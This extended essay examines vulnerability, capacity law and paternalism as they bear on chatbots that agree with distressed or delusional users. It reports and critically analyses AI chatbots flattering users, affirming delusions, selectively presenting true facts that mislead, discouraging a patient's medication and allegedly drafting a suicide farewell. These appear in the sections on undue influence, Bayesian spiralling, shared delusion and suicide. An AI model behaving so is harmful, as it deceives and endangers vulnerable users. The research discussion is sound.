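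Goodin thinks it makes no difference how the dependence arose. Rogers and colleagues disagree, following the philosopher Eva Kittay. On their view, the company would owe the widow more if the chatbot's agreement had led her to drop her friends than if she had been alone from the start.

Neither view settles whether the chatbot harmed her, because Goodin leaves the meaning of "interests" open. If her interests are whatever she prefers, the chatbot protects them every evening by agreeing with her.

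Rogers and colleagues distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability. Everyone has inherent vulnerability because people have bodies and depend on each other, and age and illness increase it. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may pass, as the widow's might. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships and unjust institutions, or from attempts to help that leave people with less control over their lives. Rogers and colleagues therefore think vulnerable people need support in making their own decisions as well as protection from harm.

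### How protection turns into control

In 1979 the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, listed racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions as vulnerable groups. Critics argue that such lists encourage ethics committees to exclude whole groups from research, which leaves doctors knowing less about how to treat them.

Rogers and colleagues also criticise the Australian government's response to a 2007 inquiry into the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children in the Northern Territory. Among other measures, the government controlled how people in dozens of communities spent half their welfare payments, whether or not they had ever neglected a child. Rogers and colleagues argue that this policy treated vulnerable people as incompetent and made them more vulnerable.

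A chatbot company could make a similar mistake by refusing to discuss hospitals with anyone recently bereaved. The widow would lose a source of information because of a label, and might turn to a worse source. The philosopher Florencia Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability in layers rather than as a label. The widow's insomnia, isolation and distrust of hospitals expose her to different risks, and someone could help with each without treating her as incapable.

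### When someone else has overborne a person's will

Avoiding labels altogether would leave some people without the help they need. In England and Wales, the High Court can protect certain adults who have capacity under its inherent jurisdiction, a power that comes from common law rather than statute. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *DL v A Local Authority* in March 2012. DL was in his fifties and lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court's "great safety net"* (2012). 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* reports allegations that he was aggressive towards his parents, controlled whom they saw, tried to make his father sign over the house, and pressed for his mother to enter a care home against her wishes. He disputed most of this, but the judges assumed it was true to decide the legal question.

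The judges also assumed that both parents had capacity, so the Mental Capacity Act gave no power to intervene. DL argued that the Act was a complete code and that adults with capacity may choose to live in a risky or exploitative home. The court replied that Parliament had not abolished the older power. It also thought respect for autonomy was a reason to keep that power, because using it could help people regain control of their own decisions.

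Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) gives Mr Justice Munby's 2005 description of the adults a court can protect: those who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to choose freely or give genuine consent. The court can also protect someone who is reasonably believed to be in this position. In *DL*, Lord Justice Davis warned that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that an unwise decision does not by itself justify intervention.

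Any order must be necessary and proportionate. In DL's case, a temporary injunction barred him from mistreating his parents and left them to make their own decisions. The court called this approach "facilitative, rather than dictatorial". It intervened to restore the parents' freedom to decide. If they can decide for themselves once their son stops threatening them, a judge who decides for them takes that freedom away.

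Judges have not always kept to this aim. One quoted by the legal blog Suesspicious Minds did, refusing to stop a woman known as EF from seeing her partner or travelling to Brazil because the orders would have restricted the person they were meant to protect. But Garden Court Chambers' *A Local Authority v BF* reports that in 2018 Lord Justice Baker left in place an interim order that prevented a man with capacity from going home. He confirmed that the inherent jurisdiction can sometimes extend to depriving a person of liberty.

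Lewis (2021), in *Safeguarding Vulnerable Autonomy*, describes a worse case. Mr Mazhar, a 26-year-old with muscular dystrophy, used a ventilator at home. His health trust had no staff for one weekend and told a judge that his relatives were influencing him oppressively. Without hearing from him, the judge ordered his removal to hospital against his wishes. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the order was wrong and had "manifestly insufficient evidence" to support it. Lewis thinks the error went beyond poor evidence, because a court that classes an adult as vulnerable may fail to ask whether his decision fits his own values, even though a man under pressure from his family may still choose what he would have chosen anyway.

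### Is steady agreement undue influence?

English courts may set aside a gift if the giver trusted the recipient and the gift is hard to explain except by the recipient's influence. In medical cases, they ask whether persuasion has left a patient unable to decide for herself. The widow's trust in her chatbot could meet part of the test for gifts. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, such trust often begins when a chatbot proves useful for ordinary tasks. The user then moves on to private matters, partly because she doesn't fear being judged. In one case they describe, a man who first used ChatGPT for his son's assignment became convinced within three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking formula.

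But undue influence usually moves a person away from what she wanted. DL allegedly wanted his father's house, and his father had to be forced to give it up. The widow's chatbot agrees with what she already suspects, so it does not overbear her will. The company may profit if she keeps talking to the chatbot, but it gains nothing from her refusing an operation. A chatbot comes closer to undue influence when it turns someone against other advisers, as ChatGPT did when it discouraged the London patient from taking olanzapine.

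Munby's last category fits the widow better. Lewis notes that Munby's examples of what can prevent a free choice include misinformation, tiredness and depression, as well as deception. A court that extended this reasoning to chatbots would still have to choose a suitable order. Banning her from using the chatbot would restrict the person the court was trying to protect, as in EF's case. Arranging for an independent surgeon to go through her husband's records with her would help her decide while leaving the decision to her.

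### How good reasoning can reach a false conclusion

The widow could become confident of a cover-up without making a mistake in her reasoning, even if the chatbot never lied to her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show this with a model of a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

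*new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if there was a cover-up ÷ its probability if there was not)*

Suppose she starts with even odds that there was a cover-up. Each new fact has a 3/5 chance of looking suspicious if there was one and a 2/5 chance if there was not. Each suspicious fact therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5.

On each of 25 evenings, the chatbot finds two facts and tells her one. Since there was no cover-up, both facts should be reassuring on about 9 evenings, both suspicious on about 4, and one of each on the other 12. A chatbot that never lies but always supports her suspicion will report a suspicious fact on about 16 evenings and a reassuring one on the other 9. The seven extra suspicious facts bring her odds of a cover-up to 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1.

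| What she learns over 25 evenings | Suspicious facts | Reassuring facts | Her confidence in a cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact each evening, picked at random | 10 | 15 | 12% |
| The fact that best supports her suspicion | 16 | 9 | 94% |
| Both facts each evening | 20 | 30 | 2% |

Her only mistake is to assume that the chatbot picks facts at random. A capacity assessor would probably miss this mistake, because the assessor tests how she uses information, not how the chatbot selected it.

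In this example she voices the same suspicion every evening. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the user's stated opinion varies with her confidence, so chance matters more early on. The same flattering chatbot leads some simulated users to the truth and others to certainty about a falsehood. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but didn't prevent it.

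They also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. She did much better, but when between 10% and 50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, it still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above 50%, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. Selected true facts misled her more than invented ones, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

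The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. The unwarned user calculates perfectly but has a false belief about her source. The warned user is closer to ideal, and there is a mathematical limit on how often she can go wrong. If she starts at even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she thought possible. Even that rate would mean many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots. Real users may also do worse than the model. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but kept spiralling.

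An informed-preference theorist can discount the widow's thanks without calling her irrational, because she was missing half of the evidence. Someone could correct this by showing her the other half.

### Shared delusion and its limits as a comparison

Some researchers compare long conversations with chatbots to *folie à deux*, or shared delusion, which the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described in 1877. In the classic form, one person develops a delusion and a more suggestible person who lives closely with them comes to share it. The two are often cut off from others. Separating them sometimes ends the second person's delusion.

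In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether users and chatbots reinforce each other in this way. They used 390,447 messages to and from 19 people, apparently the same people whose logs Moore and colleagues had studied. A language model classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later ones would be delusional too, and how quickly this effect faded.

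| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Influence is measured in log-odds, so an influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. Users had a stronger but briefer effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including any delusional replies it has already given.

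A version of the model in which chatbots had no effect on users fitted the logs much worse. But Mehta and colleagues stress that predicting later messages from earlier ones does not prove causation. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could affect what a user writes for hours. The labelling may also have exaggerated the link. The language model was given the three previous messages along with each one it labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

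The comparison with *folie à deux* fits the isolation and mutual reinforcement, but not the roles. In the classic form, the person who first has the delusion persuades the other. With a chatbot, the user often supplies the idea and the chatbot keeps it going. Mehta and colleagues point out that their labels describe what a chatbot wrote, not any belief or inner state. The user is therefore the only patient to treat, and a developer can directly change how the chatbot responds.

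That side already varies greatly between models. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with distressed users, some with delusions and some without. When users had delusions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed them in fewer than 5% of replies, while three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. Chatbots that had accepted more of a user's premises failed more often to direct the user towards help, but how warmly they had acknowledged the user's feelings was not linked to these failures. So a chatbot could comfort the widow about her loss without agreeing with her about the hospital.

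### Conspiracy beliefs

Suppose the widow joins an online group and comes to share its members' belief that hospitals routinely conceal deaths. This is a conspiracy belief but probably not a delusion, since other people share it and it is about how hospitals treat everyone, not about a special message to her. Evidence might also change her mind, as it did for many participants in the experiment on conspiracy theories. If she began to think that newsreaders were signalling to her about her husband, a psychiatrist would have more reason to suspect a delusion.

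But Mehta and colleagues cite research suggesting that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that the clinically serious ones stand out for how strongly people hold them, how much they think about them and how much distress they cause. Talking to an agreeable chatbot every evening could increase all three without changing the belief's content.

Whether anyone may override her refusal depends partly on whether her belief is a delusion. Doctors cannot operate on her merely because she believes something false about hospitals. A soft paternalist might object that she is as uninformed as the man with the tablets. But a general power to override choices based on conspiracy beliefs would let officials judge which suspicions were false, including suspicions about themselves. Hospitals have sometimes concealed mistakes. Her doctors can show her the records and argue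 with her, but she can still refuse. The chatbot's agreement may therefore have been against her interest even though nobody has the right to override her resulting decision.

### Suicidal wishes

Some people who want to die appear to pass every part of a capacity test. In 2007 Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old from Norwich, harmed herself and called an ambulance. She gave hospital staff a letter that refused life-saving treatment and said she had come because she did not want to die alone or in pain. Doctors judged that she had capacity, and she died without the treatment. A coroner later found that forcing treatment on her would have been unlawful.

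Clinicians disagree about such cases partly because they disagree about how depression affects judgement. A depressed man may correctly say that most people with his condition recover, yet be unable to believe that he will. One doctor may take his pessimism as a considered prediction, while another sees a symptom that stops the man applying the facts to himself. Doctors who worry about missing symptoms also point out that suicidal wishes often come and go, so a patient who passes a capacity test on a day when the wish is strong may die acting on a wish that might have faded.

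Other clinicians reply that if wanting to die proves incapacity, nobody who wants to die can pass a capacity assessment. They can cite the 2015 case in which the court upheld a woman's refusal of dialysis even though it followed a suicide attempt. They also worry that patients who expect doctors to detain them will stop being honest about their thoughts. The law adds to the disagreement, because a doctor who considers capacity may conclude that she must respect a refusal, while a colleague who considers the Mental Health Act may conclude that he can detain the same patient.

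A short delay is easier to justify than prolonged control. Like the official at Mill's bridge, a doctor can hold someone just long enough to see whether a wish to die passes. The argument weakens the longer the person keeps wanting the same thing for the same reasons.

Respecting a capable person's refusal of treatment does not require approving of it. Someone who thinks it would have been wrong to force treatment on Wooltorton can still condemn the farewell that ChatGPT allegedly wrote to Zane Shamblin. English law similarly does not treat suicide as a crime, but it does criminalise intentionally encouraging it, whether or not the person encouraged has capacity.

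### Minors

English law gives less weight to a young person's refusal than to an adult's. The Mental Capacity Act's presumption of capacity applies from age 16, and a younger child may consent to treatment if she understands it well enough. But in a 1992 case about a 16-year-old with anorexia, the Court of Appeal held that judges can override even a competent minor's refusal. Critics object that a right to accept treatment but not to refuse it gives young people little real power to decide. Defenders answer that young people's values are still forming and that they have more of their lives to lose.

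Even without delusions, young people's approval of validation can be a poor sign that it benefits them. Chandra and colleagues compare chatbot sycophancy to co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose found that children and adolescents who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

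## What patients say later about having been overridden

Some patients who object to being detained or medicated later say that the doctor was right, and defenders of compulsory treatment have long relied on this change of mind. A chatbot user may do the reverse, welcoming a reply during an episode and condemning it afterwards. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the later judgement counts for more than the earlier one.

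In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed what he called the "thank-you" theory of civil commitment. It is usually stated as the view that overriding a patient is justified if he would be grateful after recovering. Stone's own test was more guarded. According to Robitscher, a psychiatrist and lawyer who quoted it in a review of Stone's monograph, the test was whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness and suffering would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, an incompetent refusal, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. He wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law.

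The theory resembles an informed-preference standard in which the recovered patient acts as the adviser. Railton's fully informed adviser is imaginary, but researchers can ask a recovered patient what he thinks.

### How many patients come round

Early studies of patients' later views were weak. In 1983 John Kane and colleagues went back to 35 involuntary patients who had strongly objected to being committed, and found that their objections had softened. But people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, so some softening would probably have appeared whatever the hospital did.

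Later researchers questioned larger groups. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission and again some weeks after discharge. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, asked involuntary patients in 11 European countries to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and counted anything above 5 as approval. Priebe had already used a similar scale with patients from 22 English hospitals, in a study published in 2009. Also in 2009, Gareth Owen and colleagues reported on London patients who had lacked capacity at admission. They checked whether each patient had regained capacity before asking whether doctors had made the right decisions for them.

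| Study | First interviewed | Followed up | Approved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues, United States | 433 voluntary and involuntary patients | 62%, some weeks after discharge | 52% of the 64 who had said they did not need hospital |
| Priebe and colleagues, England | 778 involuntary patients | 51%, after one year | 40% |
| Priebe and colleagues, 11 countries | 2,326 involuntary patients | 78% after one month, 69% after three | 55%, then 63% |
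| Owen and colleagues, London | 115 patients who lacked capacity | 82%, at discharge or after one month | 83% of the 35 who had regained capacity, 41% of 49 who had not |

The American figure includes people who had entered hospital voluntarily despite their doubts. Among the objectors whom a hospital had committed, 61% still thought afterwards that they had not needed to be there. Few patients changed their minds in the other direction (9 of 198). Gardner and colleagues also found that 44% of objectors who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who did not feel coerced. Only 8 of 23 objectors who denied having a mental illness changed their minds. These patients were the least likely to approve afterwards, although their approval matters most for defending the thank-you theory.

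Approval also depended on the hospital. After three months it ranged from 46% in Örebro, Sweden, to 86% in Naples. Differences in the countries' laws can explain part of this variation at most. Priebe and colleagues compared the laws on seven safeguards, such as a court decision and guaranteed legal help. Germany had all seven and 70% approval, and England had one and 54%, but Sweden had five and the lowest approval. The researchers also visited only one to five hospitals in each country. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their care in the first week were more likely to think a year later that their admission had been justified. Stone's reference to "that particular institution" matters because a patient's approval partly reflects how the hospital treated him.

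Approval also does not keep rising over time. In 20 of the English hospitals, 45% of patients approved after one month and 50% after three, but across all 22 hospitals, 40% approved after a year. The comparison is rough because people dropped out. *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients*, which uses the same English patients, counts 546 at one month, 473 at three months and 396 at one year. By then, some had also been readmitted against their will, which may have changed how they saw the first admission.

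The missing patients could shift all of these figures. In the European study, 1,497 people answered the question after three months, and 63% approved. If the people who took part in the first interview but gave no answer at three months were included, the approval rate could be anywhere from 41%, if they all disapproved, to 76%, if they all approved. The first interviews covered only half of the eligible patients, and 826 people had refused to take part, perhaps including some of the angriest.

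Owen and colleagues provide the best evidence for Stone. Of the 21 patients who had regained capacity after a compulsory admission, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them and 2 disagreed. When patients who had not regained capacity are included, 58% approved, which is close to the European figure after one month. The middling averages in the other studies may therefore combine people who can judge their treatment with people who are still too ill to.

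However, the capacity test may partly produce this result. Someone who recovers and concludes that he was never ill may fail the test for lack of appreciation, and his complaint then counts among the views of those who lack capacity. The patients who had not regained capacity also had some reason to be dissatisfied, since a month of treatment had not restored it.

### What an approving answer can mean

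A patient can accept that he needed to be in hospital without being grateful for having been forced to go. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their questions after discharge, patients described as much coercion as before and were no happier about how staff and relatives had treated them. The patients had changed their minds only about whether they needed to be in hospital. Gardner and colleagues compare this to an ordeal that people think made them stronger, even though they don't want to thank whoever forced them through it.

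Gardner and colleagues quote a modest claim by the philosopher Alan Wertheimer that if enough patients come to approve of having been overridden, doctors may have been right not to give their refusals too much weight. Later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal. On this view, approval is evidence about how far to trust refusals made in a similar state, but it cannot show that the patients who never approve are mistaken. If 60 of 100 patients approve, the other 40 have lost their liberty partly because of what other people later said, and some of them may have been right to refuse. Gardner and colleagues had no way to identify admissions that were clinical errors.

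Some patients may say they approve in order to please staff. Half of the patients in the European study were still in hospital after a month, and a patient who wants to go home has a reason to say that the doctors were right. This is less likely in the American study, where researchers from outside the clinical team interviewed people in the community and promised confidentiality. Relief could also make people judge everything that had happened more kindly. Gardner and colleagues tested this, reasoning that a better mood should have improved patients' answers to every question about their admission, but the answers did not all improve.

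Adaptation is harder to rule out. A person who has spent three weeks on a locked ward can't undo the stay, and may find the memory easier to live with if he believes the stay was necessary. He could believe this and still describe the coercion accurately, so the pattern in the American answers doesn't rule out adaptation. Gardner and colleagues also suggest that some objectors were ambivalent from the start and admitted it only once nobody was pressing them.

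Treatment may also produce a patient's later approval of having been overridden. Staff tell him every day that he is ill, and a drug alters how he thinks. If a chatbot user's thanks count for less because the chatbot helped to create them, it seems that a patient's thanks to his psychiatrist should count for less for the same reason.

The best reply is that the recovered patient knows what the doctors did and remembers refusing it, while the man with the epilepsy tablets thanked the chatbot without knowing that his pharmacy had changed supplier. Treatment also doesn't make every patient defer to doctors. Shah and Morrin's London patient came to regret his dependence on the chatbot, but later stopped taking his olanzapine against medical advice. The reply is weak, though, when a patient's whole account of his illness comes from the people who treated him, because he may have no independent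 way to check it.

### Those who died

Follow-up studies can include only survivors. A patient who was detained unnecessarily can complain for years, but if a doctor lets someone go and he kills himself, nobody will hear what he would have thought a month later. Doctors who learned only from patients' complaints would therefore underestimate the harm of not intervening. The lawsuits against OpenAI have a similar gap, since Michael Lines lived to sue but Christian Faith Madison did not. If she approved of what the chatbot told her, her approval is final only because she died, which is no reason to treat it as her considered view.

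Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, collected written comments from people with bipolar disorder, including some who had survived suicidal episodes. One respondent often came out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful" to be alive, although the same suicidal plans returned in the next episode and felt like true desires. Another wanted to die only when depressed.

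These people can't speak for everyone who died. A larger share of those who died may have had a settled wish to die, and they would not have been grateful for rescue. Someone who avoided doctors for fear of detention, and died without help, also cannot complain about the policy. We can't learn what a person who died would have thought later, but there may be a record of what he said while he was well.

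### Asking before the episode

A person can record such a judgement in a self-binding directive, which asks doctors to override his refusal of treatment in a future episode. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he could hear the sirens. The patient writes the directive before receiving the treatment it requests, so that treatment cannot have produced his wish for it, although earlier treatment might have.

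Gergel and colleagues studied what people with bipolar disorder think of the idea, using an online survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of 932 respondents, 77% thought it a good idea, 13% were unsure and 10% opposed it. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents, 463 of whom were in favour.

Among those in favour, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. They mostly described a definite shift from one state to another, and many said only their well self could speak for them. A smaller number mentioned benefits, such as earlier treatment or a lower risk of suicide. One said that giving staff permission to detain them "gives back the power to me".

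About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the document. Another 40% thought their judgement during an episode was still valid. One enjoyed being manic, found it productive, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". A few instead wanted doctors to be free to decide at the time, without being bound by an old plan.

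The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the mailing list, which included carers, completed it, and those interested in planning ahead were more likely to reply. The question began with the statement that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. It asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agreed with, and did not mention force. Still, a third of respondents had experienced detention and so knew what force was like. They made up 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents.

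In *Ulysses looks back*, Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first published case of someone using such a directive. "Jessica", a widowed mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder, knew that when manic she stopped taking olanzapine because it made her gain weight. She feared another episode would cost her a new job. In 2021 she wrote a plan asking for hospital treatment if she became severely manic and describing how staff could tell she had lost capacity. When she became manic, she rejected the plan and said she had written it while depressed. This was plausible because she had been depressed at the first drafting meeting, but the team had postponed the work until she recovered. Doctors detained her. Almost a year later she approved of what they had done and kept the self-binding clause, although she had found the assessment at home frightening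 and asked that police attend only if necessary.

Stephenson and colleagues argue that the thank-you theory had lacked a "prospective limb", a request made in advance, and that Jessica supplied one. Her approval is stronger evidence than thanks alone because it matches what she wanted before the episode. But she is one person, and the researchers chose her case partly because she was keen to publicise directives. Also, of at least 13 professionals who dealt with her during the crisis, only two used her plan, and both had worked in a team involved in the project. In England and Wales, such a directive is only a request, which doctors should consider but need not follow.

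A self-binding directive also leaves open why the earlier self's choice should override the later self's. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles on the ethics of these directives and found that the most common dispute was whether they protect a person's autonomy over a lifetime or take it away when he most wants to use it. Jessica regarded her well self as the real one, but the respondent who valued mania did not, and no directive can settle that question for someone else. A directive is most convincing when the person has lived through both states, has chosen between them freely, and still agrees with the choice after the next episode.

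### Agreeing limits on a chatbot while well

A person who has recovered could make a similar agreement about chatbots. The man with the tablets might agree with his sister in August that she may lock his account for two weeks and ring his neurologist if he stops sleeping or starts talking about tampering again. The London patient, back at home, simply agreed to stay off ChatGPT.

Such an agreement needs less justification than Jessica's, because losing a chatbot for a fortnight is a much smaller interference than detention or an unwanted drug. Because a mistake would do less harm, his sister could reasonably act on earlier and less certain signs. The loss would still be hard on a person whose main company in the evenings is a chatbot, so the agreement ought to specify who will keep him company instead.

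It is also easier to evade, because a user can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot in a minute, while Ulysses couldn't untie himself. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that telling the chatbot in advance to be honest may not help, so someone outside the conversation would have to enforce the limit.

That person would face the same difficulty as Jessica's doctors. During an episode, the man may say that his sister talked him into the agreement, and he may be partly right. Jessica's plan helped because it recorded her state of mind when she wrote it, included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity, and listed signs of mania in her own words, such as spending heavily and inviting strangers into her life. A private agreement between siblings would usually lack that assessment, and the sister might use the agreement to silence a true suspicion. A short fixed term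 and a named outsider who could end the lock early would limit the damage.

None of this helps in a first episode. Jessica could describe her warning signs because she had been ill several times before. The London patient had no such history, so had no reason to leave instructions.

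## Applying clinical standards to a chatbot

A doctor who suspects that the man with the epilepsy tablets has a delusion can examine him, test his blood for the medicine and find out whether he has been ill before. She can also call his sister and see him again next week. The man has told the chatbot that the tablets look wrong, and it has little information beyond what he tells it.

The law gives the doctor authority to detain him but also limits it. In England, he can challenge his detention before a tribunal. A chatbot company has no such authority over its users, but it can lock an account or change how its chatbot answers, and the user usually has nobody independent to appeal to.

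The company that ran the chatbot does have a record that doctors often lack. It could have read the 13-year-old girl's messages all along, while her parents saw them only after they took her phone. But even a complete transcript can't show whether somebody has tampered with a bottle of tablets.

### Declining to agree with someone

Overriding a person means stopping them from doing what they have chosen, or doing something to them that they have refused. Declining to affirm a person's belief does neither, which is why Mill allowed anyone to use persuasion. Capacity law also limits only overriding, so a chatbot can tell the man that it sees no sign of tampering without anyone first finding that he lacks capacity.

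A chatbot can go further by suggesting that he call his neurologist, refusing to help him write an accusation, or ending the conversation. The company can lock his account or alert a relative. Each step takes more away from him than the one before, so it needs more justification.

The man asked whether the signs pointed to tampering, so a chatbot that says "no" is answering his question, and he is still free not to take the tablets. One might object that a chatbot is a tool, like a word processor, which can be used to type a conspiracy theory. That comparison works well if he is writing a novel about a murderous pharmacist, but not when he is asking whether his own tablets were tampered with.

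### Neither confirming nor attacking a delusion

Clinicians have long had to answer patients who ask them to confirm a delusion. Aquilina and colleagues summarise the usual advice as "non-collusive empathy". The clinician acknowledges what the experience is like for the patient, avoids agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. In a 2014 study they cite, psychiatrists on acute wards asked patients about their beliefs and the emotional effects of those beliefs, but questioned the beliefs only cautiously. A patient who feels attacked may become defensive and stop confiding in the doctor.

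In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist and patient then examine the belief together. The therapist might ask the man when he first noticed the colour change, what else could explain it, and how they could find out. They might agree to show the tablets to a second pharmacist. If he asks for her opinion, she can say that she sees the matter differently without spending the rest of the session arguing about it.

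A therapist can take weeks over this, but the man could have a seizure tonight, so a chatbot following the same advice would deal with the medicine first. After acknowledging his fear, it could say that nothing he has described points to tampering, warn him that stopping epilepsy medicine suddenly is dangerous, and urge him to ring his neurologist or another pharmacist that day. Clinicians developed this approach for relationships in which the patient comes to trust them, so it may work less well in a chat he can leave at any time.

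Researchers have begun to turn the advice into tests. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses a language model to grade replies to users with psychosis. The model checks that a reply does not judge the user, try to diagnose them, or label their beliefs as delusional or as symptoms. It also checks that the reply does not validate the delusion.

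The first question makes sense for a user who has not mentioned illness, but it fits Michael Lines badly because he told ChatGPT he was worried he was in "a crazy delusion". An honest reply might have been that such experiences can be a symptom of mania and that he should see a doctor soon. A strict grader could mark that reply down for labelling his beliefs, even though he had asked for this kind of check.

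### Comforting untruths in dementia care

Some carers go further and tell comforting untruths. Suppose a woman of 85 with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when her husband will be home. He died ten years ago. If her carer tells her this, she grieves as though hearing it for the first time, and an hour later she asks again. Many carers would say he is still at work. In a 2006 study by the psychologist Ian James and colleagues, nearly all the care staff surveyed admitted to telling residents lies like this.

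Defenders of the practice argue that the truth hurts her and that she can't retain it. Even someone who thinks knowledge is good for people regardless of what they want would have to admit that she gains very little of it. Opponents reply that she may catch the lie in a clearer moment and stop trusting the people she depends on. The psychologist Tom Kitwood counted deception among the ways care homes fail to treat residents as persons. Staff can also easily describe a lie as kindness when it saves them a difficult quarter of an hour.

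A 2016 inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, advised carers to start as close to the truth as they can and move away from it only to prevent distress. Often the carer can avoid the choice by asking the woman what her husband is like, which lets her talk about him without anyone lying to her.

The defence of lying relies on facts about this woman that a carer can observe. She will forget the answer, and at worst she will wait by the window because of it. The man with the tablets remembers what the chatbot tells him and acts on it. A chatbot usually can't tell which kind of person it is talking to, so this defence gives it little excuse for agreeing with a delusion.

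### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits to optimising for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. To keep that commitment, the company needs some account of what benefits a user.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2025 that the company would "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes include pushing back to make sure that people get what they really want. What someone really wants, as opposed to what they ask for, is close to an informed preference. OpenAI had applied the same idea in a rule it published in February 2025. If a request seemed to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly say so, then respect the user's decision once they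 understood the concern. Mill's official does much the same when he warns the walker about a bridge that might be unsafe.

OpenAI departs further from users' expressed preferences when they may be ill. In October 2025 it extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and told its models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Users can't switch this rule off. An informed-preference theory supports the rule in the case of the man with the tablets. But the rule would also apply to someone who knowingly preferred to have his delusion confirmed. To justify applying it to him, OpenAI would have to hold that delusions are bad for people whatever they want, or appeal to the danger to others or to its own responsibility for its product's output.

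The latest revision came on 18 August 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in the man's question about his tablets. For users under 18, OpenAI puts safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. A teenager's wishes therefore count for less than an adult's, much as they do in English medical law.

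Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 in Claude's constitution. It considers a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if he would endorse it on reflection. Claude can simply write code for someone who has no wish to learn programming, but the case is different if he has said he wants to improve. Claude may also give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to. This is an informed-preference standard, and it departs from expressed preference when a user wants flattery or wants to talk in a way he would later regret. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic tells Claude to weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally to favour his autonomy.

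Reflective endorsement is hard to apply during an episode. In May, the man with the tablets fully endorses his reliance on the chatbot, so Claude would have to guess what he would say if he were better informed.

Under Anthropic's rule on honesty, Claude should almost never lie, even to tell the white lies most people think harmless. The rule does not rest on a theory of the user's interest, so Claude must not tell the widower that his wife forgave him, even if his fully informed self would have wanted the comfort. The rule is so strict partly because Claude talks to a great many people, who all need to be able to trust it. Claude may still be gentle in choosing what to emphasise, and it could tell him truthfully that one quarrel need not define a marriage.

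### Looking for a rare illness among millions of users

Companies could try to detect users who are ill and treat only them differently, but this is difficult because few users are ill. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

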